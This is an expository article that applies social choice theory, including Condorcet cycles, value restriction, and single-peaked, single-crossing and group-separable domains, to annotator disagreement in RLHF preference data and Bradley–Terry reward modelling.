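# When majority rankings of annotators stay transitive: Condorcet domains and diversity in preference data

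## Annotator comparisons, majority votes and the problem of cycles

Preference data are records of judgements by people, called annotators, about which of several texts written by a language model is better. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model to produce more of what people favour. Annotators disagree, so training on their judgements amounts to a kind of vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle. Even when every voter ranks three options consistently, a majority can favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings from which no such cycle can arise, however many voters hold each ranking. The theory of these sets was developed for elections and committees, but it applies equally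 to annotators.

### From comparisons to scores

A language model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks the best one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the resulting dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Some projects instead ask annotators to rank several responses, and then usually split the ranking into pairs.

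A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is itself a neural network, usually a language model with a different last layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under this model the chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

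$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A gap of zero gives a chance of 50%, a gap of one about 73%, a gap of two about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L(r) = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons in the dataset and each score also depends on the prompt. A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response already scores well above the rejected one, and a great deal when the order is wrong. Only gaps matter: adding ten to every score changes nothing.

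In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, even a small gap in score can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another when that penalty is weak, so it matters which one scores higher.

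The formula has one score per response and no term for the annotator. It therefore treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues find this assumption reasonable where people largely agree and doubtful where they hold different values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors were hired for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The researchers screened the contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or ambiguity. To the extent that the rest reflects real differences in what people want, the score is a collective decision, and we can ask whether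 it follows the majority.

### Rankings, profiles and majorities

Each of m annotators has a *ranking* of the same n responses to one prompt, which is a strict order of all n from best to worst. The ranking abc places a over b and b over c. There are n! possible rankings, so three responses allow six. The *profile* lists every annotator's ranking, including repetitions. A *domain* is a set of rankings that annotators are allowed to hold, regardless of how many hold each. If two annotators hold abc and a third holds cab, the profile is abc, abc, cab, and every ranking in it belongs to the domain {abc, cab}.

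The *majority relation* puts a over b when more than half of the annotators do. With an odd number of annotators, no pair can tie. The relation is transitive if, whenever it puts a over b and b over c, it also puts a over c. It is then itself a ranking of the responses. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response by majority. A *Condorcet cycle* is a sequence of majority preferences that leads back to its starting response, such as a over b, b over c and c over a.

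The smallest example needs three annotators and three responses:

| Annotator's ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
| bca | b | b | c |
| cab | a | c | c |
| Majority | a, two to one | b, two to one | c, two to one |

Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the votes are combined. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same three rankings with margins, counting +1 for each annotator on one side of a pair and −1 for each on the other. The average margin is one third in favour of a over b, b over c, and c over a, so no link in the cycle is weaker than the others.

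No scores can reproduce these majorities. Matching the first two requires r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), which together imply r(a) > r(c), but matching the third requires r(c) > r(a). A larger network, more data or a different formula in place of Bradley–Terry would not help, because the argument uses only the fact that numbers are ordered. Bradley–Terry training on these nine votes produces three equal scores, which predict an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one.

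### When scores can follow the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is tied, responses can be scored so that the majority-preferred response in every pair scores higher exactly when the majority relation has no cycle. The argument above shows that a cycle rules out such scores. If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten. Otherwise, one could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it, and because the set is finite, this would eventually return to an earlier response and complete a cycle. Giving the unbeaten response the score n, where n is the number of responses, then removing it and repeating with the rest for n − 1 and so on down to 1, produces scores that agree with every majority.

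Any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three, so a condition that rules out cycles on every triple of responses rules out all cycles. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one. Repeating this comparison reduces a cycle of any length to a cycle of three.

A transitive majority requires less than an exact fit to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, so the odds are two to one in each comparison. The model multiplies these odds, so it requires odds of four to one, or 80%, for a over c. If only 60% prefer a to c, the majority is still transitive, but the preferences violate the model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that in such cases training returns only the best approximation,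 which need not rank the responses as the majority does. The training loss is closer to the Borda score, a points system, than to a majority vote.

A Condorcet winner also doesn't guarantee a transitive majority. Adding a fourth response d to the top of each ranking in the example gives dabc, dbca and dcab. Now d beats every other response, but majorities still prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Someone who needs only the best response can ignore this cycle, but it matters for a reward model, which has to score all four responses.

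### Why the number of responses matters

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own majority relation, and a cycle on one prompt implies nothing about other prompts. A cycle requires at least three responses. MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, contains 10,461 items, each with a prompt, two responses and four annotators' judgements. A single item can therefore show how much annotators disagree, but it cannot contain a cycle.

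To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses at once. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap so much in content that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate items, so the team processed all pairs from one prompt together. Pairs from one person's ranking are always consistent with each other. When several people rank the same set, however, the majority preferences could form a cycle among any three responses, and there are four such triples among four responses and 84 among nine.

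How often cycles form depends on how many annotators hold each ranking. For three responses, Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. They also proved that if at least three annotators each pick a ranking uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real annotators do not pick at random, so the uniform case is best read as a model of disagreement with no structure.

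Current practice is at the low end of the range. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual maximum at four responses per prompt. Annotators for its dataset, Community Alignment, choose the best of four responses, which identifies each person's top choice but not how they would rank the other three.

### How annotation differs from an election

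Voting theory assumes a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, each of whom ranks every candidate. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how annotation differs. There are infinitely many possible responses, and annotators see only a small sample. Each annotator judges a few pairs, different annotators judge different pairs, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the system. An election produces one or a few winners, but reward modelling must produce a function that can score any text, including texts that did not exist when the annotators made their judgements. Developers therefore judge the function by how well it predicts preferences on new material, whereas voting theorists ask which formal properties a rule satisfies on the ballots already cast. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores must generalise from the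 responses people saw to new ones, from the training prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population.

If a population's majority preferences form a cycle on any three responses, no score function agrees with all of them, however many other responses exist and however few of them anyone has compared. An and Du (2026) are therefore too cautious on this point when they conclude, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that the classical impossibility theorems are suggestive for RLHF but settle nothing directly. Cycles are, however, harder to detect in RLHF than in the classical setting.

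The main reason is sparse data. According to Xiao and colleagues, usually at most one person labels each comparison. Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones, HH and PRISM. The older two have one annotator per prompt, while Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on 2,582 prompts. Collecting a single vote per pair can produce a cycle that would not appear if every annotator voted on every pair. For example, if three annotators hold the rankings abc, abc and cab, the majority ranking is abc. But if the first is asked only about a and b, the second only about b and c, and the third only about c and a, the recorded votes are a over b, b over c and c over a, which form a cycle. A single vote per pair can also hide a cycle that does exist. In the three-annotator example above, asking only the first annotator about all three pairs gives the ranking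 abc.

Even complete counts for every pair leave the annotators' rankings uncertain. For example, two annotators with the rankings abc and cba split evenly on all three pairs, and so do two with acb and bca. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Pairwise counts are therefore enough to find a cycle, but not to find out which domain the annotators' rankings come from.

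Annotators may also lack a single fixed ranking. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course lists preferences that drift during labelling and intransitive preferences within one person when the material is complex. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The sample was tiny, and the study concerned personalised answers, where opinions may be unusually changeable, but a theory built on fixed rankings is only an idealisation of such people.

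The remaining questions within that idealisation are which restrictions on annotators' rankings rule out cycles and how much disagreement those restrictions allow. If all annotators hold the same ranking, there can be no cycle. The same is true if only two rankings are in use, because with an odd number of annotators one of the two has a majority, and that ranking is the majority ranking. Larger sets of rankings need a restriction on every triple of responses, known as a never condition. A *Condorcet domain* is a domain from which every profile with an odd number of annotators has a transitive majority relation. A domain with only one ranking meets this definition but cannot describe a diverse public, so the value of the guarantee depends on how varied the rankings in a Condorcet domain can be.

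## The rule that excludes cycles: one restriction on every triple of responses

We can identify a Condorcet domain by taking three responses at a time and checking which of their six possible orders occur in the domain. This avoids checking its infinitely many profiles one by one, which would be impossible. A domain is a Condorcet domain exactly when every triple contains a response that never comes first among the three, one that never comes in the middle, or one that never comes last.

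This condition is called value restriction. In *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, Sen (1966) showed that majority decisions are consistent under conditions more general than several already known to economists, including the single-peaked preferences of Black and Arrow. In their book *Condorcet Domains*, Puppe and Slinko (2025) attribute the full equivalence to Ward and Inada as well as Sen. The proof is short and uses little more than counting.

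### Why a cycle needs three particular orders

Suppose more than half of the annotators prefer a to b, more than half prefer b to c, and more than half prefer c to a. Any two majorities of the same annotators overlap, so at least one annotator prefers both a to b and b to c, and therefore ranks the three responses abc. By the same reasoning, the majorities for b over c and c over a share someone who ranks them bca, and the majorities for c over a and a over b share someone who ranks them cab. This cycle therefore requires all three orders, however many annotators there are and wherever they rank the other responses.

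Conversely, if a domain contains rankings with these three orders, one annotator for each is enough to produce the cycle.

A cycle can also run the other way, with a over c, c over b and b over a. It requires the orders acb, cba and bac, which are what you get by writing a, b and c clockwise around a circle and reading anticlockwise from each letter. Reading clockwise gives the other three possible orders, abc, bca and cab. A domain is safe on the triple if it lacks at least one clockwise order and at least one anticlockwise order.

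### The nine never conditions

There are three ways to leave out a clockwise order and three ways to leave out an anticlockwise one, which makes nine combinations. Each is equivalent to a never condition. Among the clockwise orders every response comes first once, in the middle once and last once, and the same holds for the anticlockwise orders. Only two of the six orders put b last, for instance: the clockwise cab and the anticlockwise acb. The rule "b is never last" therefore removes one order of each kind. Three responses and three positions give nine such rules, one for each combination:

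| | Without acb | Without bac | Without cba |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without abc** | a never first | c never last | b never middle |
| **Without bca** | c never middle | b never first | a never last |
| **Without cab** | b never last | a never middle | c never first |

At most four of the six orders can survive. Any set of five contains all the clockwise orders or all the anticlockwise ones, so it allows a cycle. Slinko (2020), in *Generalisation of the Danilov-Karzanov-Koshevoy Construction for Peak-Pit Condorcet Domains*, lists the three sets of four that remain once we ignore differences in how the responses are labelled. In a cycle of three, every response beats one rival and loses to the other. Each rule guarantees a response that does not fit this pattern:

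| Rule | Surviving orders | What happens in a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| b never first | abc, acb, cab, cba | More than half put a first, or more than half put c first. That response beats both others. |
| a never middle | abc, acb, bca, cba | Everyone who puts a over b also puts a over c. So a beats both others or loses to both. |
| b never last | abc, bac, bca, cba | More than half put a last, or more than half put c last. That response loses to both others. |

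A response that no annotator ranks last might be a moderate answer that everybody finds tolerable but nobody loves. One that is never ranked in the middle divides people. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, suggest that Donald Trump was such a candidate in 2016, with voters ranking him first or third among three but not second.

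Because "never" allows no exceptions, a single annotator among thousands who holds a fifth order removes the guarantee that the majority ranking is transitive. The ranking may still be transitive. For example, if 51% of annotators hold abc, the majority ranking is abc whatever the others think. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* accordingly treats value restriction as a sufficient condition for one profile and gives a separate condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Value restriction is necessary only if the guarantee has to hold however many annotators choose each ranking.

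### From three responses to any number

As the previous section showed, a majority relation without ties is transitive if it has no cycle of three. A domain over n responses is therefore a Condorcet domain exactly when every triple satisfies at least one never condition. The conditions can differ from triple to triple. For example, the rankings might never place a last among a, b and c, and never place c in the middle among b, c and d.

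This makes any list of rankings easy to check. For each triple, we delete all other responses from every ranking and see which orders remain. In the domain {abcd, bcda, cdab}, deleting d leaves abc, bca and cab, so the domain violates the restriction.

Going the other way, from rules to rankings, is harder. Suppose a is never last among a, b and c, b is never last among a, b and d, c is never last among a, c and d, and d is never last among b, c and d. A ranking can satisfy any one of these rules, but none can satisfy all four, because whichever response is last overall is also last in the triple where its rule forbids that. Puppe and Slinko report a result by Guttmann and Maucher that, for a list of never-middle rules, deciding whether any ranking satisfies them all is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

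Rules can also be consistent but needlessly strict. Suppose b is never first among a, b and c, and never last among a, b and d. Suppose also that c is never last among a, c and d, and never first among b, c and d. Then neither b nor c can be first or last overall, and only abcd and dcba satisfy all four rules. Any two rankings form a Condorcet domain, so a looser set of rules would achieve as much.

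For this reason most of the theory concerns *maximal* Condorcet domains, which lose the guarantee if any other ranking is added. Every maximal domain consists of all the rankings that satisfy some list of never conditions, one for each triple. Every Condorcet domain satisfies such a list, and if a maximal domain left out a ranking that also satisfied its list, that ranking could be added without losing the guarantee. But the set of all rankings that satisfy a list is not always a maximal domain, as the pair abcd and dcba shows.

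### Odd and even numbers of annotators

The definition of a Condorcet domain covers only odd numbers of annotators because an even number can tie. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses abc and another ranks them cab. Both prefer a to b, but they split on b against c and on c against a. If a tie means that two responses are equally good, then b equals c and c equals a, yet a beats b. No scores can put a above b and also give equal values to the responses in each tied pair.

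Puppe and Slinko prove that strict majorities also form no cycles when the number of annotators is even. Every strict majority then leads by at least two votes, and adding one annotator from the same domain reduces each lead by at most one. Any cycle would therefore remain with an odd number of annotators, which the definition rules out.

The same argument gives a way to break ties when the number of votes is even. Adding one ranking from the domain as an extra vote cannot overturn any strict majority, and it makes the total odd, so the result is transitive.

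### Closed domains and medians

The majority ranking can be one that no annotator holds. Suppose three annotators hold the rankings bacd, acbd and abdc, each of which is abcd with a different pair of neighbours swapped. One annotator supports each swap and two oppose it, so the majority ranking is abcd. The three rankings form a Condorcet domain that does not contain abcd.

Adding abcd still leaves a Condorcet domain, and this is true in general. If D is a Condorcet domain and an odd number of annotators from D have the majority ranking R, then adding R to D gives a Condorcet domain. Puppe and Slinko (2018), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, prove this by constructing a larger profile in which votes cancel out. The never conditions give a quicker proof. If b is never first among a, b and c, then more than half of the annotators put a first or more than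 half put c first, so the majority ranking does not put b first either. The other two kinds of never condition work the same way. The majority ranking therefore satisfies every never condition that the annotators' rankings satisfy.

A Condorcet domain is *closed* if it contains the majority ranking of every profile with an odd number of annotators. Every maximal domain is closed, since otherwise one could enlarge it. Any other Condorcet domain can be closed by adding finitely many rankings. So a new judge who reproduced the majority ranking of earlier annotators could join them without making a cycle possible.

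Closed domains also have a geometric description. One ranking lies *between* two others if it agrees with them on every pair of responses they both rank the same way. A *median* of three rankings lies between any two of them. At least two of the three rankings agree on any given pair of responses, and the median must agree with those two, so it is the majority ranking of the three. In the example, abcd is the median of bacd, acbd and abdc. The rankings abc, bca and cab have no median, because their majorities form a cycle.

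Puppe and Slinko show that a domain is a closed Condorcet domain exactly when every three of its rankings have a median within the domain. This condition on three rankings at a time therefore rules out majority cycles among any number of annotators whose rankings belong to the domain.

To draw such a domain, make a point for each ranking and join two points if no other ranking in the domain lies between them. The result is a *median graph*, a network in which any three points have exactly one point that lies on shortest routes between each two of them. Once we add abcd, the example becomes a star with abcd at the centre and three arms:

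| Ranking | Swap from abcd | Neighbours in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | none | bacd, acbd, abdc |
| bacd | a and b | abcd |
| acbd | b and c | abcd |
| abdc | c and d | abcd |

Every median graph comes from some closed Condorcet domain, but not always from a maximal one. Puppe and Slinko prove that if the graph of a maximal domain has no loops, it must be a single line, which is the single-crossing case. The star has no loops but is not a line, so its domain is not maximal and another ranking can be added. For example, adding badc, which makes two of the swaps at once, turns two arms of the star into a square.

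### What majority rule gains on a Condorcet domain

On a Condorcet domain with an odd number of annotators, majority preference is transitive, so the same response wins a knockout contest whatever the order of comparisons. The annotators also never unanimously prefer another response to the winner. Puppe and Slinko show what can happen without transitivity, using the profile abcd, bcda, cdab. Suppose an evaluator compares c with b, then the winner with a, then the winner of that comparison with d. Majorities eliminate c, then b, then a, so d wins, although all three annotators prefer c to d.

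Majority rule also gives annotators, alone or in groups, no reason to misreport their rankings, provided that they care only about which response wins. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, call this a folk theorem and prove it in a few lines. Suppose x wins when everyone is honest, but one or more annotators prefer y. They already vote for y against x, and x wins anyway. Misreporting cannot give y any more votes against x, so it cannot make y the winner.

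The guarantee holds for majority rule but not for other rules on the same domain. Suppose three annotators rank the responses abc, two rank them bac, and the Borda score decides the winner. Response a gets eight pairwise votes and b gets seven. If the two who prefer b report bca instead, a drops to six and b wins with seven. Both bac and bca obey the rule that b is never last, so the restriction does not prevent this manipulation. Majority rule still picks a, by three votes to two. This matters for reward models because Bradley–Terry training is closer to Borda scoring than to majority rule.

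The folk theorem also assumes that a Condorcet winner still exists after false reports. This is always true if the reports stay inside a Condorcet domain, but a labelling interface that accepts any order allows reports outside it. Suppose three annotators hold the rankings abc, bca and cba, so that b wins. If the third annotator reports cab instead, the majorities form a cycle, and the outcome depends on what the rule does when there is no Condorcet winner.

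Dasgupta and Maskin propose choosing at random from the smallest set of candidates that beat everyone outside it, which here contains all three responses. They prove that this extended rule is strategy-proof on any domain without Condorcet cycles, even if voters can report rankings from outside the domain. However, their definition counts a lie as unprofitable whenever it risks an outcome that some member of the lying group likes less than the honest one, so the result offers less protection against annotators willing to take that risk. The third annotator's lie could lead to a, their least preferred response, but if they value c at 10, b at 1 and a at 0, lying would raise their expected value from 1 to about 3.7.

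Some rules other than majority rule are also strategy-proof on a Condorcet domain, meaning they give no annotator a reason to lie. Puppe and Slinko (2024), in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*, describe rules that keep a default ranking and reverse a pair only if everyone agrees. Suppose the domain is {abc, acb, bca, cba} and the default is abc. If all annotators put b over a but disagree about b and c, the result is bca. Everyone in this domain who puts b over a also puts c over a, so both pairs are reversed and the result is transitive. These rules favour the default heavily.

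Fewer strategy-proof rules remain when the rule has to work on more profiles. Campbell and Kelly consider all profiles with a Condorcet winner, an odd number of voters and at least three candidates. If the number of candidates is finite and each can win, majority rule and dictatorship are the only strategy-proof rules on these profiles. *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule* (Powers and Wells, 2023) completes a related result for three or more voters, whether their number is odd or even. On profiles with a Condorcet winner, majority rule is then the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

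Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, extend the analysis to rules that use chance. They use "Condorcet domain" for the set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner, not for a set of rankings. They consider rules under which every candidate can win with certainty on some profile. With an odd number of voters, the strategy-proof rules of this kind on the Condorcet domain are mixtures of majority rule and random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and adopts that voter's favourite. Adding even one profile without a Condorcet winner leaves only random dictatorship, provided that small changes to individual rankings still connect all the profiles in the set.

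Honest majority voting therefore extends beyond Condorcet domains to all profiles that have a winner. But whether a report keeps a profile in that larger set depends on the other reports. On a Condorcet domain, an annotator who knows the permitted rankings can tell whether a report is allowed without knowing what anyone else reports.

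## Three kinds of structured disagreement: single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable

Never conditions describe which orders are missing from a domain, but not why annotators would avoid them. Three well-studied families of Condorcet domains have structures that could explain this. Rankings are single-peaked when the responses lie on a line and each annotator has a favourite point on it. They are single-crossing when the annotators lie on a line, and group-separable when annotators choose between nested groups of responses. The annotation examples below are invented.

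### Single-peaked: responses on a line

Suppose four answers to a question differ only in length. Answer a is one sentence, b a paragraph, c a page and d several pages. Each annotator has a favourite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. Someone whose favourite is b may put either a or c second, but cannot put d above c. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) traces the idea of such single-peaked preferences to Duncan Black, who in 1948 considered votes on quantities such as a price or a tax rate.

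A ranking is *single-peaked* on a line if, moving away from the favourite on either side, each response ranks below the one before it. Eight of the 24 rankings of four responses qualify:

| Favourite | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|
| a | abcd |
| b | bacd, bcad, bcda |
| c | cbad, cbda, cdba |
| d | dcba |

Of any three responses on the line, no annotator ranks the middle one last. An annotator whose favourite is the middle response or lies to its left prefers the middle response to the right-hand one, and an annotator whose favourite lies to the right of the middle response prefers the middle response to the left-hand one.

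We can count the rankings by filling in places from the bottom. Only a response at one of the two ends of the line can come last. Once it is removed, only a response at one of the two ends of the remaining line can come next to last, and so on until one response is left. That makes n − 1 choices between two options, so there are 2^(n−1) rankings, or 256 for nine responses.

With an odd number of annotators, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median annotator, who is in the middle when we line annotators up by their favourites. The full majority ranking need not match any annotator's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give the example abcd, bcda and cbad, whose majority ranking is bcad. The median annotator can change when we remove the winner b and look for the next one.

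The guarantee depends on a single shared line. Elkind and colleagues study a condition for several lines, such as length and formality: if a response lies between two others on every line, no annotator ranks it below both. With two lines, every collection of rankings of up to four responses meets this condition for some choice of lines. Annotators usually see at most four responses, so the two-line condition does not rule out any collection of their rankings, even one that produces a majority cycle.

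Arrow's single-peakedness is more general than Black's. In every triple, some response must never be ranked last, but these rules need not come from a single line. For example, suppose b is never last in any triple that contains it, and c is never last among a, c and d. Eight rankings satisfy these rules: abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, bcda, cbda, bdca and dbca. No line fits them, because b would have to lie between every two of the other three responses. Puppe and Slinko report that every maximal domain of Arrow's kind has 2^(n−1) rankings for n responses, as Black's does. Apart from relabelling, there are two such domains for four responses and 17,024 for eight, and in each case only one is Black's.

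Reversing every ranking in a single-peaked domain gives a *single-dipped* one, in which the middle response is never first. This could happen if annotators want a request either fulfilled or declined, and nobody likes a half-finished attempt best.

### Single-crossing: annotators on a line

Now suppose a programming question has four answers, ordered from most to least explanation: a is a full tutorial, b is code with a paragraph of explanation, c is code with short comments, and d is bare code. The annotators range from beginner to expert. For any two answers, such as the tutorial and bare code, if one annotator prefers the one with less explanation, so does everyone with more experience.

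A domain is *single-crossing* if we can put its rankings in a row so that each pair of responses switches order at most once along the row. Puppe and Slinko give an example with four responses, shown here with letters for their numbers:

| Ranking, from beginner to expert | Pair that has just switched |
|---|---|
| abcd | none |
| bacd | a and b |
| bcad | a and c |
| bcda | a and d |
| bdca | c and d |
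| dbca | b and d |
| dcba | b and c |

At least one pair must switch between each ranking in the row and the next, and each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs can switch only once. A single-crossing domain therefore contains at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is seven for four responses and 37 for nine. Other rows of seven are possible because the pairs can switch in a different order.

To see why cycles cannot occur, take any three responses that the first ranking in the row orders xyz. Response y comes last only at points in the row where z has overtaken y but y has not yet overtaken x. It comes first only where y has overtaken x but z has not yet overtaken y. These two situations cannot both occur in the same row, so y is either never last or never first. In the example, d overtakes c before c overtakes b, so c is never first among b, c and d. In the other three triples, the middle response is never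 last.

The majority ranking is also easy to find. For any pair of responses, the annotators who prefer one stand at one end of the row, and those who prefer the other stand at the other end. With an odd number of annotators, the larger group always includes the one in the middle. The majority ranking is therefore the median annotator's ranking, a result that Elkind and colleagues credit to Rothstein. In the programming example, this is the ranking of the annotator with median experience.

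Neither of these two families contains the other. The seven rankings above are not single-peaked, because bdca does not fit the line abcd and no other line fits the remaining six. The single-peaked domain contains bcad, bcda, cbad and cbda, which cannot all appear in a single-crossing row. They include all four combinations of the order of b and c with the order of a and d, but two pairs that each switch only once along a row can produce only three.

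Preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing when each annotator has an ideal length in words and always prefers the answer closer to it. Suppose answers a, b, c and d have 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. An annotator who prefers b to c must have an ideal below 150, and one who prefers d to a must have an ideal above 225. No annotator can hold the ranking bcda, because it requires both. The other seven single-peaked rankings are possible, and they form a single-crossing row.

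### Group-separable: choices between nested groups

A user asks for a joke about a politician. Response a tells one with a disclaimer, b tells one without a disclaimer, c declines with a reason, and d declines without a reason. Every annotator cares first about whether the model should comply, so some rank both jokes above both refusals and others rank both refusals above both jokes. Annotators also differ about which joke is better and which refusal is better.

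We can describe this situation with a tree that splits the responses into two groups, then splits each group again until every response stands alone. At each branch, an annotator ranks one whole group above the other. A domain is *group-separable* if all its rankings can be obtained from one tree in this way. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) interprets each branch as a feature with two variants, where voters disagree about which variant is better.

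The tree in the joke example is *balanced*, because all the responses are equally far from the first split. A *caterpillar* tree separates one response at a time. Suppose instead that a declines the request, b tells a cruel joke, and c and d tell mild jokes of different lengths. The first split then separates a from the rest, the second separates b from c and d, and the last separates c from d.

| Tree | Group-separable rankings |
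|---|---|
| Balanced | abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, cdab, cdba, dcab, dcba |
| Caterpillar | abcd, abdc, acdb, adcb, bcda, bdca, cdba, dcba |

*Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko, 2015) lists the balanced domain as an example of a maximal Condorcet domain. For the caterpillar, *Explaining Preferences by Multiple Patterns in Voters' Behavior* (2022) shows how to construct rankings without a tree, by listing any selection of the responses in alphabetical order and then the others in reverse alphabetical order. For example, selecting a and c from a, b, c and d gives acdb.

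Every triple satisfies a never-middle condition. At the first branch that separates any of the three responses, one response goes to one side and two go to the other. Each annotator ranks the single response above both others or below both, so it is never in the middle. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* that the converse fails. For example, the rankings abcd, bdac, cadb and dcba satisfy a never-middle condition on every triple, but the four responses can't be split into two groups so that every ranking places all of one group above all of the other.

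A tree with n responses has n − 1 branch points, and the two groups at each can be ranked in either order. This gives 2^(n−1) rankings, as many as in the single-peaked domain. Domains of the same size can still differ in outer diversity, which measures how close a random ranking is, on average, to the nearest ranking in the domain. Among maximal Condorcet domains on six responses, the caterpillar domain has the highest outer diversity.

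The majority relation is also transitive because the order of any two responses depends only on the branch where they part, so a majority vote on all pairs amounts to a separate vote at each branch. Suppose three annotators hold cdab, bacd and abdc. Relative to abcd, each reverses a different branch of the balanced tree. The other two outvote that annotator there, so the majority ranking is abcd, which none of the three holds.

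### Why single-peakedness has a special place

Each of these structures is sufficient for transitive majorities, but none is necessary. Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, shows that three further premises leave only Black's version. If a Condorcet domain satisfies all three, its rankings are single-peaked on one line, and if it is also maximal, it contains every ranking that is single-peaked on that line. The domains described above show that each premise is needed:

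| Premise | Meaning for annotators | A domain that lacks only this premise |
|---|---|---|
| Every response comes first in some ranking. | Each response could be someone's favourite. | The seven single-crossing rankings, where c is never first |
| The domain is connected: swaps of two neighbours lead from any ranking to any other without leaving it. | Between any two opinions there is a chain of permitted opinions that differ by small steps. | The balanced group-separable domain |
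| Two rankings are exact opposites. | Two permitted opinions disagree about every pair. | The eight rankings of Arrow's kind |

The proof examines one triple at a time. Let x, y and z be three responses that appear in this order in one of the two opposite rankings, and therefore as zyx in the other. A chain of small steps must connect xyz to zyx. If it starts by swapping x and y, it continues through yxz and yzx. If it starts by swapping y and z, it continues through xzy and zxy. The domain cannot contain the results of both first swaps, because yxz, xzy and zyx form a cycle. The second chain never puts y first, and the domain can contain no more than these four orders of the triple, so this chain contradicts the premise that every response is someone's favourite. Only the first chain remains, in which y is never last. This holds for every triple, and the same ranking always determines the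 middle response, so that ranking is the shared line.

The premise about favourites often fails for responses sampled from a model, because some are bad. If we delete every response that nobody could rank first, the remaining responses are still possible favourites and the other two premises still hold, so the theorem applies to the remaining responses.

Two annotators can't have exactly opposite rankings if all annotators agree on even one pair, perhaps because one answer is true and the other is false. Puppe and Slinko report a theorem by Slinko that a maximal domain that meets the other two premises is still single-peaked in Arrow's sense, even if it contains no exactly opposite rankings.

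Connectedness is harder to justify. Puppe considers it one of the most restrictive assumptions because it rules out opinions that cluster around a few positions. Annotators who disagree about whether a model should comply with a request may form such clusters, with nobody in between.

Puppe presents the theorem as a conditional defence of single-peakedness, but says the evidence that people's preferences are single-peaked is mixed. The theorem also implies that if annotators' possible rankings satisfy the three premises but are not single-peaked, some mix of those annotators produces a majority cycle, though not necessarily the mix that a developer has hired.

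### Annotators who weigh features

Reward models usually calculate a score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the response. If annotators judged responses the same way, each with their own weights, we could derive their domain from the features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced this setting as *linear social choice*.

Suppose there are two features and no annotator gives either a negative weight. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change a ranking, so we can write them as 1 − t and t, with t between 0 and 1. For an annotator with weight t on the second feature, the difference in score between responses x and y is

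$$s_t(x) - s_t(y) = (1-t)(x_1-y_1) + t(x_2-y_2)$$

This difference is linear in t, so it crosses zero at most once, and each pair of responses switches order at most once when we line up the annotators by t. The domain is single-crossing, and the majority ranking is that of the annotator with the median t, provided nobody gives two responses the same score.

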